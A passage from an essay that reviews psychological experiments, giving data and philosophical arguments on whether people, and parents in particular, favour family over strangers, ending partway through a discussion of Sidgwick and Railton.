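Everett and colleagues hypothesise that partner choice explains the ratings for friends and spouses. People rely on friends and spouses when they are ill, poor or in danger. A friend who always did the most good overall would desert them whenever strangers needed the help more, so it is safer to choose friends who recognise special obligations. If people have chosen partners this way for long enough, those with partial intuitions will have received more help and left more descendants, which could be why such intuitions are common.

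The hypothesis fits the difference in how people judge spouses and presidents. A wife expects to gain from her husband's partiality, but almost no citizens belong to the president's family, and the rest lose out if the president favours it. Everett and colleagues add that voters would hardly praise a leader who neglected the country to help a poorer country, so they may want leaders who are impartial only among their own citizens.

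However, the argument has a gap, because Susan favoured her grandson, not the participant. To want her as a friend for selfish reasons, participants had to infer that someone who honours duties to family will also honour duties to friends. This inference seems reasonable but is not certain, since loyalty to one person can come at another's expense, as when a man always puts his mother before his wife.

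Participants in the second study were no more willing to risk money on partial partners, although they should have been if they trusted them more. They could send up to 30 cents to a partner. The researchers doubled the money, and the partner decided how much to send back. Participants first learned whether the partner thought a woman called Amy should help her relative or the strangers. They sent about 18.5 cents in either case, and they expected the impartial partner to return slightly more. The third study used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Just over 70% cooperated, whichever choice their partner had favoured. But 73% cooperated with a partner who had rejected killing for the greater good, compared with 57% with one who had approved of it.

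Everett and colleagues concede that this is a problem for their hypothesis but suggest that two motives may have cancelled out. Participants may have distrusted the impartial partner, but as strangers themselves they stood to benefit from that partner's kindness to strangers. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a game between anonymous strangers is a poor test of whom people would rely on in a crisis.

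Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, did find a difference in similar games. They ran three experiments with 1,378 people on Credamo, a Chinese survey platform. In their dilemma, which is close to Godwin's, a firefighter can save either his mother or a famous peace negotiator whose work could save many lives. Participants learned whom their partner in the game thought the firefighter should save.

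In the first experiment, four players each had 100 tokens to keep or put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Participants put in 55.75 tokens on average when a partner had favoured the mother and 51.45 when the partner had favoured the negotiator. In the other two experiments, participants had ten tokens and could send some to a single partner, and the researchers tripled the amount sent. In the second experiment, participants sent 6.14 tokens to a partner who favoured the mother and 4.39 to one who favoured the negotiator. In the third, they sent 6.57 and 5.27.

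It is not clear why Xu and colleagues found what Everett and colleagues did not. A mother's death is much worse than a broken-down car, and Chinese participants may take duties to parents more seriously than Americans do. Everett and colleagues paid bonuses that depended on the game, whereas Xu and colleagues describe only a flat fee, and people may be more willing to express disapproval when they lose no money by it.

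As with Godwin's fire, some participants may have objected more to ranking people by their usefulness than to disloyalty to mothers. Xu and colleagues did not include a version with two unrelated victims, which could have tested this.

Participants in the second experiment rated the partner who favoured the negotiator as much less warm (3.76 out of 7, compared with 5.50) but about equally competent, and the difference in warmth statistically accounted for much of the fall in trust. This agrees with Hughes's finding about empathy. The third experiment provides weaker support because its published figures for warmth are inconsistent. The two groups average 3.22 and 3.88, but a table gives 4.72 as the average for all participants.

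Xu and colleagues also gave participants in the third experiment the impartial beneficence half of the Oxford scale. Those with high scores trusted the two kinds of partner about equally, so impartial people may lose little trust among those who share their outlook. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result from outside the laboratory in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*. They compared 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, and each donor's closest friend or relative, with 71 ordinary pairs. They found no significant link between impartial altruism and the quality of the relationship, and the donors' friends and relatives were more impartial than their counterparts in the ordinary pairs. With so few pairs, the researchers could have missed a small reduction in relationship quality. But if impartial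 people can find each other, they need not go without friends, and partner choice would put less pressure on them than the hypothesis suggests.

### Duties or congenial company?

The ratings of Susan as a friend or a wife are weak evidence that people believe in special obligations, because someone who thinks morality is impartial might still prefer a partial friend or wife. Similarly, a man may hope that his brother would lie to the police for him and still think the lie would be wrong.

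The experiments by McManus and colleagues are better evidence of a belief in duties. Participants said that helping a relative fulfilled an obligation more than helping a stranger did, and they thought worse of people who ignored a relative. The Debbie case is even stronger evidence. Participants preferred the professor who didn't meet her cousin's daughter to the one who did. If they had been thinking only about whom they would like on their side, they should have made the opposite choice, because a relative who bends the rules for her family is useful to have.

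Blame and guilt are also responses to a broken duty. In *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues found in three studies of 1,716 Americans that people who endorse impartial beneficence assign blame and feel guilt more evenly across relationships. So people who reject it vary their blame more with the relationship. They would have little reason to do this if partiality were only a pleasant trait in a companion.

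But the duty looks modest in the cases these researchers chose. On average, participants didn't think John had violated an obligation by helping the stranger instead of his cousin. They didn't think it wrong of Susan to give her money away, and in most of the studies they rated impartial people as no less moral. They may even admire impartiality when it takes nothing from anyone. A grandmother, for example, can sympathise with children abroad as much as with her grandson and still pay for his car. *Against Empathy Bias* reports two studies with 604 participants, in which people placed a high moral value on feeling empathy equally for everyone.

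The results for Susan fit an option to favour family better than a special obligation to do so. People judge that she may fix the car, and most would advise it, but they don't think she does wrong if she buys the nets instead. The case for a special obligation is stronger when someone ignores a relative and helps nobody. Neither result settles what people think a parent owes a young child, because the relatives in these stories were mostly distant cousins, elderly mothers and a grandson old enough to drive. People who forgive Susan for buying mosquito nets instead of fixing the car might not forgive her for buying them instead of feeding a five-year-old.

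## Studies of children and of different cultures

If people start out caring only about their families, and reasoning leads them to care about everyone else, then young children should be more partial than adults. Peter Singer says in *The Expanding Circle* that over human history altruism has "broadened from family and tribe to nation and race", and he credits our capacity for reason. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that individuals develop similarly. In his model, children and adolescents gradually become able to work out that all human beings have value, whatever their society's conventions.

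Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, argue that recent experiments often show moral concern narrowing with age rather than widening. In several of them, younger children thought that people had to help distant others, while older children and adults were less inclined to think so. This evidence bears more directly on Kohlberg than on Singer, since a society's concern could widen over centuries even if each child's concern narrowed between the ages of five and ten.

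### Who has to help a hurt child?

The main evidence about family comes from Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda. *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies with 1,140 participants in total, including children aged about five to ten. The children heard stories in which a child was hungry or had fallen over, and the child's parent, a friend or a stranger saw what had happened. The experimenter then asked whether that person *had to* help.

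According to *Marshall*, a set of anonymous study notes on Knowt, the first study tested 102 American children, and the second tested 592 children and 446 adults across the five countries. Participants in the second study considered each bystander separately, so they couldn't excuse the stranger on the grounds that a parent was also there.

In every country, younger children generally thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to help. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents had to. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help. In Uganda, older children were even more likely than younger ones to think so.

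This description of the results comes from the 2025 review by Marshall and colleagues. The abstract of the original study describes a weaker contrast between countries. Older children and adults tended to think parents more obliged to help than friends, and friends more obliged than strangers, though the difference was larger in some cultures than in others. Both descriptions can be true, because a ten-year-old in Japan may think that a stranger has to help and that a parent has to help even more. The study also averaged fewer than 120 children per country, spread over several years of age, so it is hard to say exactly when views change in each place.

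A yes-or-no question could make young children look more impartial than they are, because a child who thinks a mother's duty is far stronger than a stranger's would still answer "yes" about both. *Children's and Adults' Reasoning about Prosocial Obligations in Relational Contexts*, a 2019 conference abstract covering four studies with 331 children and 171 adults, describes a more sensitive test. Participants rated how mean a parent, a friend and a stranger were in stories where none of them helped. Five- and six-year-olds rated all three as equally mean, while eight- and nine-year-olds and adults rated the parent as the meanest and the stranger as the least mean.

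The researchers concluded that a general tendency to judge people harshly after something bad happens explains part, but not all, of the younger children's ratings. They tested for this tendency by adding characters who did not know that anyone needed help. Children of all ages rated these characters as less mean than those who knew, so the younger children were not just reacting to the accident. The younger children still rated a parent and a stranger who both knew as equally mean.

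### What changes as children grow up

Children of all ages in the German and American samples agreed that parents must help their own children, but their views about whether other people must help changed with age. If a six-year-old thinks that anyone who sees a hurt child must help, this general duty is enough to explain why the mother must. By the age of nine or ten, many children no longer believe in the general duty but still believe that the mother must help. They seem to have learned that people may choose not to help a child unless the child is their own.

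*Does Distance Matter?* (Marshall and Wilks, 2024) reports a study of 406 adults and American children aged five to nine. Experimenters asked them about pairs of strangers, some living within walking distance of each other and others a plane journey apart. The experimenters pointed out that people can help others who are far away, for instance by giving money. Children of about six were more likely than children of about eight, or adults, to say that one stranger would have to help the other, and distance made less difference to their answers.

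Younger children tended to justify their answers by how bad the situation was. One said that the person "might have broken her leg". Older children more often denied that anyone had to help, and one explained, in words close to a definition of an option, that "everyone gets to choose what they want to do".

Young children do draw some distinctions between people. When the experimenters said explicitly that two strangers belonged to the same group or to different groups, participants of all ages generally thought people had a greater duty to help members of their own group. When the strangers differed only in their food, music and games, only adults thought this affected the duty to help. A six-year-old may therefore think strangers have to help each other, but expect less of them if they belong to different groups.

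In their review, Marshall and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the narrowing. Parents and teachers may tell small children to be kind to everybody and teach them the exceptions later. Young children may not yet understand that time and money are limited, so that helping one person can mean not helping another. Or they may still be learning what friendship, kinship and distance involve. If the second explanation is right, we can learn little from young children's answers about whether they are utilitarians, because someone who has not noticed that help is scarce has not yet formed a view about who should get it.

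### Duties to family in different cultures

In the five-country study, participants in Japan, India and Uganda thought more people had to help than participants in Germany and the United States did. Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues suspect that this difference is related to collectivism, an emphasis on the group over the individual. But collectivist values usually stress duties to one's own group, not to strangers. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the strangers as members of their group, since all the characters in a story had the same ethnicity and presumably lived in the same community. The countries also differed in wealth and other ways, so the study can't show that collectivism was responsible.

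People can believe in strong duties to strangers without believing in weaker duties to family. In an earlier survey that Marshall and Wilks describe, Baron and Miller asked students in India and the United States about their moral responsibility to donate bone marrow to a first cousin in the same town, a stranger in the same town or a stranger on the other side of the world. The Indian students felt more responsible than the American students in all three cases. Both groups felt less responsible for the distant stranger than for the stranger in their own town. International trolley experiments mostly involve only strangers, so they wouldn't show that a culture demands more of people towards both relatives and strangers.

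People in modern China may also give parents something like the special standing that Mencius gave to fathers. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that a parent, a superior at work, a colleague or a salesperson had wronged them. In one scenario, you do 80% of a job and the other person gives you only half the pay. The 454 Chinese participants in the first study judged parents least harshly and salespeople most harshly. In the second study, 236 Chinese students again judged parents least harshly, but by a small margin. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the wrongness of the parents' behaviour at 5.37 on average, compared with 5.61 for superiors.

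The third study compared 301 Chinese participants with 273 Americans. The Chinese participants were stricter than the Americans about superiors, colleagues and salespeople but more lenient about parents, so the relationship made more difference to the Chinese participants' judgements. Age may also explain part of the difference between the groups, because the Americans were 44 years old on average and the Chinese participants 28. The size of the effect of relationships is unclear, because the article gives the same confidence interval for the second study, which used a seven-point scale, and the third, which used a 100-point scale, and at least one of these is probably a mistake.

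These results concern what people tolerate from their parents, not what parents owe their children. A son might accept half the pay from his father because he thinks children should defer to their parents, or because he assumes his father will spend the money on the family anyway. We can't infer from either attitude whether he thinks his father should save him before two strangers.

A culture's beliefs about helping strangers may also differ from how its members treat strangers. Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 from the urban United States, Canada, Peru, rural Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador, who live by hunting and growing food. According to Duke University, children in the more industrialised societies were more likely to cooperate with strangers. This may be compatible with the five-country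 study, in which older Ugandan children were the most likely to say that strangers had to help, because a child may believe that anyone who sees an injured child must help and still be wary of sharing with a stranger.

### Children who share with strangers and expect favouritism

Research on children's behaviour does not show that concern steadily narrows with age. In some studies, older children give more stickers to strangers than younger ones do, and give up more of their own things to correct an unfair division. In others, toddlers readily help strangers but become choosier about whom they help as they grow up. In their review, Marshall and colleagues say the behavioural findings are too mixed to support a firm conclusion.

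Small children sometimes favour people they know. *Children's Expectations and Understanding of Kinship as a Social Category* reports that three- to five-year-olds preferred to share with siblings and friends over strangers, but had no strong preference between a sibling and a friend. Children give up little by sharing in such experiments, so Spokes and Spelke (2018), in *At 4.5 but not 5.5 years, children favor kin*, had them work for the rewards. Children played an increasingly difficult geometry game to win stickers for a parent, a sibling, a friend or an unfamiliar child, and could stop whenever they liked. The 24 children aged about four and a half played more rounds for family than for others, but the 24 aged about five and a half did not. The difference between the two age groups could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that favouritism fades within a year.

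Very young children also expect favouritism from others. Stanford News' *When resources are limited, infants will favor group loyalty over fairness* describes experiments in which one-and-a-half-year-olds watched an animal puppet hand out cookies. The infants expected the puppet to share equally when there were plenty of cookies, but to give them all to its own kind when there were only enough for that group. Two-and-a-half-year-olds had similar expectations about toys.

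By the age of four, children can use favouritism to work out who is whose parent. In an online experiment, 68 children aged four to seven saw cartoons in which a woman either gave two children two treats each or gave three to the main character and one to the other child. Even four- and five-year-olds took the unequal split as a sign that she was the main character's mother. Six- and seven-year-olds were also more likely to predict favouritism from a mother than from a neighbour.

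This is consistent with the finding that young children think everyone has to help. A child may have noticed that mothers give their own children more without thinking that mothers ought to. Marshall and Wilks mention earlier work in which younger children took relationships into account when they predicted who would help, but not when they said who had to help.

By the age of six, children may begin to think that parents have a duty to help their children. Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello, in *Young children's moral judgments depend on the social relationship between agents*, gave pairs of four- and six-year-olds stories in which helping had a cost, such as giving up one's own water to a thirsty child. Six-year-olds expected a parent to make this sacrifice for their own child more than they expected a child to make it for another child. The children were also more likely to say things like "She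 has to help" about the parent. However, the parent was an adult and the other helper was a child, so the children may have thought that any adult has to look after a thirsty child.

### When someone has to choose

In the five-country study, the bystander is a stranger with one child to help and nothing more important to do. A utilitarian would say that the bystander must help, but so would many people who put their own children first. People can believe that everyone has a duty to help and also that some people have a stronger claim to be helped. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the children's judgements about relationships and distance did not involve a trade-off. McManus and colleagues found that adults' judgements of someone who helps a stranger depend on whether that person does so when nobody else needs help or instead of helping a relative.

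Other experiments do make children choose, though not between family and strangers. In *Who would you save?*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 253 children aged 5 to 10 and their mothers which of two people to save, where the two differed in age and sex. Even the youngest children did not value all lives equally. As children got older, they increasingly favoured younger people, and they favoured their own sex less. Mothers preferred to save younger people and females.

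These results fit Kohlberg better than the five-country study does, because the children became less partial to their own sex as they grew up. Their growing preference for younger people may not be a bias. Cao and colleagues suggest that children come to understand that old people have less time left. A utilitarian might save the younger person for the same reason, because that person probably has more years of well-being to lose.

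The children may have picked up some of these preferences at home. For her master's thesis, *Transmission of the Valuations of Human Lives Between Mother and Child*, Mendoza (2023) gave a similar task about a sinking ship to 149 children aged five to nine and 123 mothers, and found that the mothers' choices were related to the children's. Mothers may pass on their values, but shared culture or genes could also explain the relationship.

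*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* comes closest to a test that could measure partiality, because it varied the numbers on each side. In its two studies, a total of 622 adults and children aged five to nine chose whether to save people or animals. Children often chose several dogs over one person, and most chose ten pigs over one person. Almost all adults would save one person over even a hundred dogs or pigs. Young children can evidently answer such questions, and many of them give numbers more weight than species, which adults hardly ever do.

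Researchers could use the same method to have children choose between saving a brother and saving a growing number of unfamiliar children. A six-year-old might save her brother over any number of them and still say that a stranger has to help someone who has fallen over in a playground.

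## What people do with their money, time and organs

Children who say that a stranger has to help, and adults who answer a questionnaire, don't have to give up anything themselves. Researchers can learn how much people will give up, and for whom, by looking at what they do with their own money, time and organs.

### Family budgets and charity

*The Cost of a Child in 2025* (2025), by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, estimates that raising a child to the age of 18 in the UK costs a couple at least £251,018 and a lone parent £287,219, including rent and childcare. These figures are the cost of a standard of living that members of the public consider the acceptable minimum, not what parents spend. Many parents can't afford this minimum. If both parents in a couple with two children work full time on the minimum wage, they can cover only 82% of their family's costs.

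People in the UK gave about £14 billion to charity in 2025, according to the Charities Aid Foundation's *UK Giving Report 2026* (2026), which bases its estimates on a large annual survey. Civil Society's *Charitable giving from Brits fell by 10% to £14bn last year* (2026) reports that £727 million of this, about 5%, went to overseas aid and disaster relief. The Office for National Statistics counted 29.0 million UK households that year, so giving averaged about £480 per household, including about £25 for overseas aid and disaster relief.

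| Yearly amount | £ |
|---|---|
| Minimum cost of one child, lone parent | 15,957 |
| Minimum cost of one child, couple | 13,945 |
| Average household's gifts to charity | 483 |
| Part of those gifts for overseas aid and disaster relief | 25 |

A couple who spent the minimum on one child and gave the average amount to charity would spend £29 on the child for every £1 they donated, and more than £550 for every £1 they donated to overseas aid. Most households give less than the average, because a few large donors pull it up. Only 55% of adults gave or sponsored anyone in 2025. *Public donations dropped by nearly 10% between 2024 and 2025* (Lake, 2026) reports a mean monthly donation of £65 and a median of £26. Other causes also help foreigners, and taxpayers fund government aid, though the government plans to cut this from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income in 2027.

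British parents' spending doesn't show that they value their own child 550 times as much as a child abroad. Somebody has to feed and house the child, and a utilitarian would usually want the parents to do it. Few donors know what it costs a good charity to save a life. People also spend much of the money they don't give to strangers on themselves. A childless couple who spend their money on holidays and give nothing to overseas aid are not showing parental partiality. Spending above the minimum, on things like piano lessons, would be a better measure, but we would still need to know what the parents would have done with the money if they had no children.

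Self-interest seems to play a large part in how people use their time. The British government's *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) found that 25% of people in England give unpaid help at least once a month to individuals who are not relatives, and 18% volunteer that often through a group or club. Of the people asked why they didn't volunteer through a group, or didn't do it more often, 51% mentioned work, 36% mentioned other things they did in their spare time, and 21% said they had to look after children.

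### Generosity and social distance

Psychologists measure partiality more directly by asking how much people would give up for someone close to them and for someone more distant. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then choose repeatedly between some money for themselves and a fixed sum for a person on the list. The amount they would forgo falls as the person's number rises, which psychologists call social discounting. It roughly follows the formula

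v = V / (1 + kN)

where N is the person's place on the list, v is the amount forgone for that person, V is the amount before any discount for distance, and k measures how steeply generosity falls.

In *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, Stegall, Collette and colleagues (2019) gave this task to 40 American students. The other person always stood to receive $75. The median answers gave a V of $67.19 and a k of 0.055. For the tenth person on the list, the formula gives 67.19 / (1 + 0.055 × 10), or $43.35.

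| Place on the list | Amount forgone so that this person gets $75 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $63.69 |
| 10 | $43.35 |
| 20 | $32.00 |
| 50 | $17.92 |
| 100 | $10.34 |

Someone who counted everyone equally, and thought a dollar did everyone the same amount of good, would forgo up to $75 for anybody on the list. The students would forgo slightly less than this even for the person closest to them, and they gave that person about six times the weight of the hundredth. That weight is modest in terms of the example of the father with one boat. But number 1 may be a friend rather than a relative, number 100 is an acquaintance rather than a foreigner in need, and no money changed hands. A more flexible formula also fitted the answers better.

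The rate of discounting varies with upbringing. *What Makes You Generous?*, a study in China, found a discount rate (k) of 0.074 among people raised in cities and 0.044 among those raised in the countryside. At these rates, the closest person gets about eight times the weight of the hundredth-closest in the urban group and about five times in the rural group.

People discount losses to others less than gains to others. When Stegall and colleagues asked who should lose money, the fitted formula implies that students would pay $15.84 to save the hundredth person from losing $75, and forgo $10.34 to let that person gain $75. With physical pain, the preference for oneself can reverse. *Social discounting of pain* describes experiments in which participants endured pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again, and paid more to relieve that person's pain than their own. This looks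 more like reluctance to harm people than impartial concern, since the same people might not pay to relieve pain that had nothing to do with them.

### Teenagers who pay to help their parents

Hernández, Uy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representations of the value of helping the family during adolescence*, recruited 266 people in Los Angeles, aged 9 to 15 or 19 to 20, and scanned their brains while offering them a series of trades involving real money. In a typical trade, the participant would lose $1 and someone else would gain $3. The other person was a parent or other caregiver, a friend, or a stranger who would take part later. The researchers picked ten trades at random and paid out according to the participant's decisions.

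At age 13, the participants' average age, they accepted about 54% of the costly trades for a caregiver, 46% for a friend and 37% for a stranger. The gap between caregivers and strangers widened by about one percentage point with each year. This fits the finding that American children become more selective about who has to help whom as they get older.

In every costly trade, the other person gained more than the participant lost, so an impartial participant would normally have accepted every one. Participants turned down nearly half of the costly trades that would have helped their own caregivers. Their preference for caregivers over strangers was 17 percentage points, while their preference for keeping the money was 46 points even when the caregiver stood to gain. In this task, at least, partiality towards oneself was a larger departure from utilitarianism than partiality towards caregivers.

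Participants also rated 25 statements about duties to their families, such as making sacrifices for them or supporting their parents financially in the future. Those with a stronger sense of obligation gave no more to their caregivers than others did (p = 0.966). The estimate makes a strong connection unlikely, since a difference of one point on the five-point scale went with a difference in giving of at most six or seven percentage points in either direction. However, the statements also covered chores, family meals and respect for elders, and a girl who would leave school to support her mother might see no reason to give her $3 when her mother doesn't need the money.

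### Giving to one person or to many

People often aren't willing to give more when their gift would help more people, which suggests they don't aggregate as utilitarians do. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and his colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. People show something similar with human lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people valued a plan to save 4,500 refugees more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000 and the same 4,500 were a smaller proportion of the camp.

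These participants need not reject aggregation. Someone who sees only one version of the question has no other number to compare 20,000 birds with, and may picture a single oil-covered bird and pay to help it. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that people gave more to a single sick child than to a group of children when they saw only one appeal, but favoured the group when they had to choose between the two. So people seem to think that numbers matter once they notice them, which fits the trolley experiments, where the numbers are stated explicitly.

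A related and much better-known claim is that people give more to an identified victim than to anonymous ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) let participants donate up to $5 to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about hunger in Africa.

This effect now looks small at best. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed that evidence in 2023 and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect, though the donations were hypothetical. Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 people and did not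 find that identifying a single victim increased giving.

The failed replications matter for partiality because a parent's own child is also an identified victim. If a name and a photograph were enough to double people's generosity, parents might favour their children mainly because they can picture them so vividly. That explanation is now less plausible, but these experiments can't rule it out, because a photograph of a stranger is less vivid than a child one sees every day.

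### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people do far more for strangers than the averages suggest, perhaps because they care less than others do about their families, or perhaps because they care more about everyone else. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, compared ordinary adults with heroic rescuers, aid workers and people who had donated a kidney, part of their liver or bone marrow. They gave the social discounting task to 217 of these altruists and 58 other people.

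People who had given a kidney to a stranger discounted distant people much less steeply than ordinary adults did, with a k only about a quarter as large. If we apply that ratio to the American students' curve, the closest person on the list would get about two and a half times the weight of the hundredth, instead of six times. People who had given a kidney to someone they had chosen, such as a relative, had a k about two fifths of the ordinary adults' figure. The researchers tested the donors after they had donated, so donating may itself have changed how some of them felt about strangers.

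But this analysis doesn't tell us whether donors care less about the people closest to them, because the model assumed that every group would give up the same amount for number 1. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* gives better evidence. It predicted that people who had made costly sacrifices for strangers would place less value on loyalty to their own group, but found no difference from other people. The donors differed only in caring more about harm and suffering. This fits the finding that kidney donors' close relationships are about as good as other people's. So on the present evidence, donors value strangers more than other people do, without valuing their own families less.

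They are still less partial than most people, because partiality depends on relative weight. If a father comes to care twice as much about strangers and the same amount about his son, he has halved his son's relative advantage, though his son will notice only when the father has to choose between him and a stranger.

Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor, came close to giving himself and his family no priority over strangers. He gave away most of a fortune of about $45 million, and in 2003 he gave a kidney to a stranger although his wife objected. He put his risk of dying from the operation at one in 4,000, and reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. He told Ian Parker, in the *New Yorker* profile *The Gift* (2004), that he wasn't sure two other children should die so that one of his own could live. Few parents would say that,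 and Kravinsky is not typical even of kidney donors.

### People who give away a tenth

Members of Giving What We Can, an organisation founded in Oxford in 2009, pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to charities they consider highly effective. Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026) reports that people in the UK give 0.7% of their income on average, so the minimum pledge is about fourteen times the UK average. The average is 1% worldwide and 2.8% in Nigeria, the most generous of the countries surveyed.

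Even so, people who give away a tenth of their income can still strongly favour their own families. A couple who earn £60,000 and give away £6,000 can spend the £13,945 minimum on a child, more than twice what they give to all strangers together. A pledger who keeps to the tenth and spends the rest on the family may believe that giving a tenth to strangers is a duty and giving more is optional, whereas utilitarianism sets no fixed point at which giving becomes optional.

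People who give much more run into conflicts with family life. In *Strangers Drowning* (2015), Larissa MacFarquhar describes Julia Wise, an American who, with her husband, gave away a large part of their income. Wise wanted children, but she worked out how much they would cost and concluded that having a child would in effect mean letting other people's children die. The thought made her miserable. The couple later had children and kept giving. Wise was reluctant because she took strangers' claims seriously enough to count them against the child she wanted, not because she was indifferent to family. A questionnaire about how much she loved her family would not have shown this.

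### Peter Singer's mother

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries should give far more to strangers. He has also argued that humans who have permanently lost all awareness of themselves no longer have the same claim to life as persons. In *The Dangerous Philosopher*, a 1999 profile in *The New Yorker*, Michael Specter reported that Singer and his sister were paying for carers for their mother, who had severe Alzheimer's disease. Singer's own reasoning implies that the money would have done more good elsewhere. He told Specter that such questions were perhaps harder than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother". He was giving about a fifth of his income to charity at the time.

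Singer later told Ronald Bailey of *Reason* magazine that he was not the only person making decisions about his mother, and that if the decisions had been his alone, she might not have been alive. His critics often leave this out, though it makes the case a weaker example of a philosopher abandoning his principles, since a utilitarian has to consider what his sister will accept.

If the decision had been his alone, though, he might have thought the money should go to strangers but been unable to bring himself to send it. He would then have fallen short of his own standard, which could still be correct. His critics would have a better argument if he had judged that paying for his mother's care was *right*. Singer had spent decades arguing against such judgements, so he could hardly have made this one carelessly or to suit his theory, and it would deserve some weight as an intuition against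 utilitarianism. In his remark to Specter, "different" might mean that sons have special obligations, or only that they find it hard to be impartial.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

The same difficulty affects all the evidence from behaviour. People act on love, habit and convenience as well as on their beliefs about right and wrong, so a household's budget can show what its members care about but not whether they think they are justified. Lake reports that the main reason people in the UK give for not donating is that they can't afford to. Some of them may feel guilty and be making an excuse, while others may believe that nobody has to give until their own family is comfortable. Neither group adds anything to the £14 billion, so that figure can't be used to tell them apart.

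Generous behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger might think that everyone with two healthy kidneys ought to do the same, as strict utilitarianism may well require. She might equally think that she did more than duty requires, and think no worse of people who keep both kidneys.

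## Arguments over whether parents' favouritism can be justified

Philosophers who think parents are entitled to put their own children first defend this view in two ways. Some start from the impartial premise that everyone counts equally and argue that the world goes best when parents mainly look after their own children. Others hold that parents have reasons to favour their children that don't depend on the general good.

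The impartial defences are easy to accept in ordinary cases, so a harder case tests them better. Suppose the mother knows that, this once, the piano money would do far more good protecting children abroad from malaria, even after counting her daughter's disappointment and any harm to their relationship.

### Sidgwick on the usefulness of families

Bentham said that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. Critics concluded that a utilitarian mother would have to divide her care equally among all children. Sidgwick replied in *Methods of Ethics* that they had misunderstood the formula. It tells us to count equal amounts of happiness equally, no matter whose they are, when we measure the general happiness, but not how to produce that happiness. An unequal division of care may produce more of it.

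Sidgwick gave several reasons to think that partiality towards family promotes general happiness. Affection is among the greatest pleasures people have, and caring for someone tends to strengthen it. People study the needs of those they love, and so help them more skilfully. Small children can't provide for themselves, and most people believed that families were the best known means of raising them. People who have come to expect help from their relatives are hurt when they don't get it. Sidgwick also thought that most people can love only a few others strongly. If they suppressed those attachments, they would feel only what Aristotle called a "watery kindness" towards humanity, which would be too weak to compete with self-love.

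Sidgwick went further and argued that ordinary people are utilitarians without knowing it. Everyone agrees that parents have duties to their children, but when people argue about how far those duties go, each side predicts how a proposed rule would affect people's happiness. Sidgwick took this as a sign of "latent Utilitarianism". He also noticed that people expect more courage from soldiers than from priests, as they would if they valued courage for its usefulness. But he thought the historical evidence was against the idea that people had worked out their moral rules from the consequences. He saw utilitarianism as the "adult" form towards which morality had been developing, and admitted that common morality contained some "partial aberrations".

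These qualifications make Sidgwick's claim hard to test. If a common rule promotes happiness, it supports the claim, and if it doesn't, he can call it an aberration or a relic of a rule that was once useful. The experiments on how people judge helpers provide a better test, because they remove most of the usual benefits of partiality. John had lost touch with his cousin, who needed help no more than the stranger did, yet people thought better of him when he chose to help the cousin. Sidgwick could say that they were extending a useful rule to a case where it has no use. That might explain where the intuition came from, but he would be conceding that they weren't judging this case by the effects on happiness.

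Sidgwick's defence does not help the mother with the piano money. He said that none of his reasons for special duties was "absolute and conclusive", and we have already counted all of them in this case. He also held that it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will most promote universal happiness. He can justify a general practice of parents feeding, clothing and teaching their own children, but not everything parents buy for them.

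Even the justification for that general practice depends on the facts. Sidgwick thought one could plausibly argue that children would do better in large public institutions supervised by "physicians and philosophers", and that only the study of actual societies could show whether this was true. To test whether parents have a special duty apart from any such arrangement, he imagined finding an abandoned orphan while on a desert island with his family. It was not evident to him that he would have less of a duty to feed the orphan than to feed his own children.

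Many readers will agree that the father must feed the orphan. But he can apparently feed everyone, so he doesn't have to choose, like the bystanders in the five-country study of children. If there were only enough food for one child, more readers would probably think his own child had the stronger claim.

### Railton's loving husband

A mother who kept asking whether her money could do more good elsewhere might be a worse mother, and in the long run she might do less for strangers too. Railton (1984) uses this possibility to defend partiality in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He separates the standard for judging acts, that people must do the most good they can, from the method of choosing them. His "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts this standard but thinks in whatever way will lead to the best life by it. Railton compares such a person to a tennis player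 who wins more matches once he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game.

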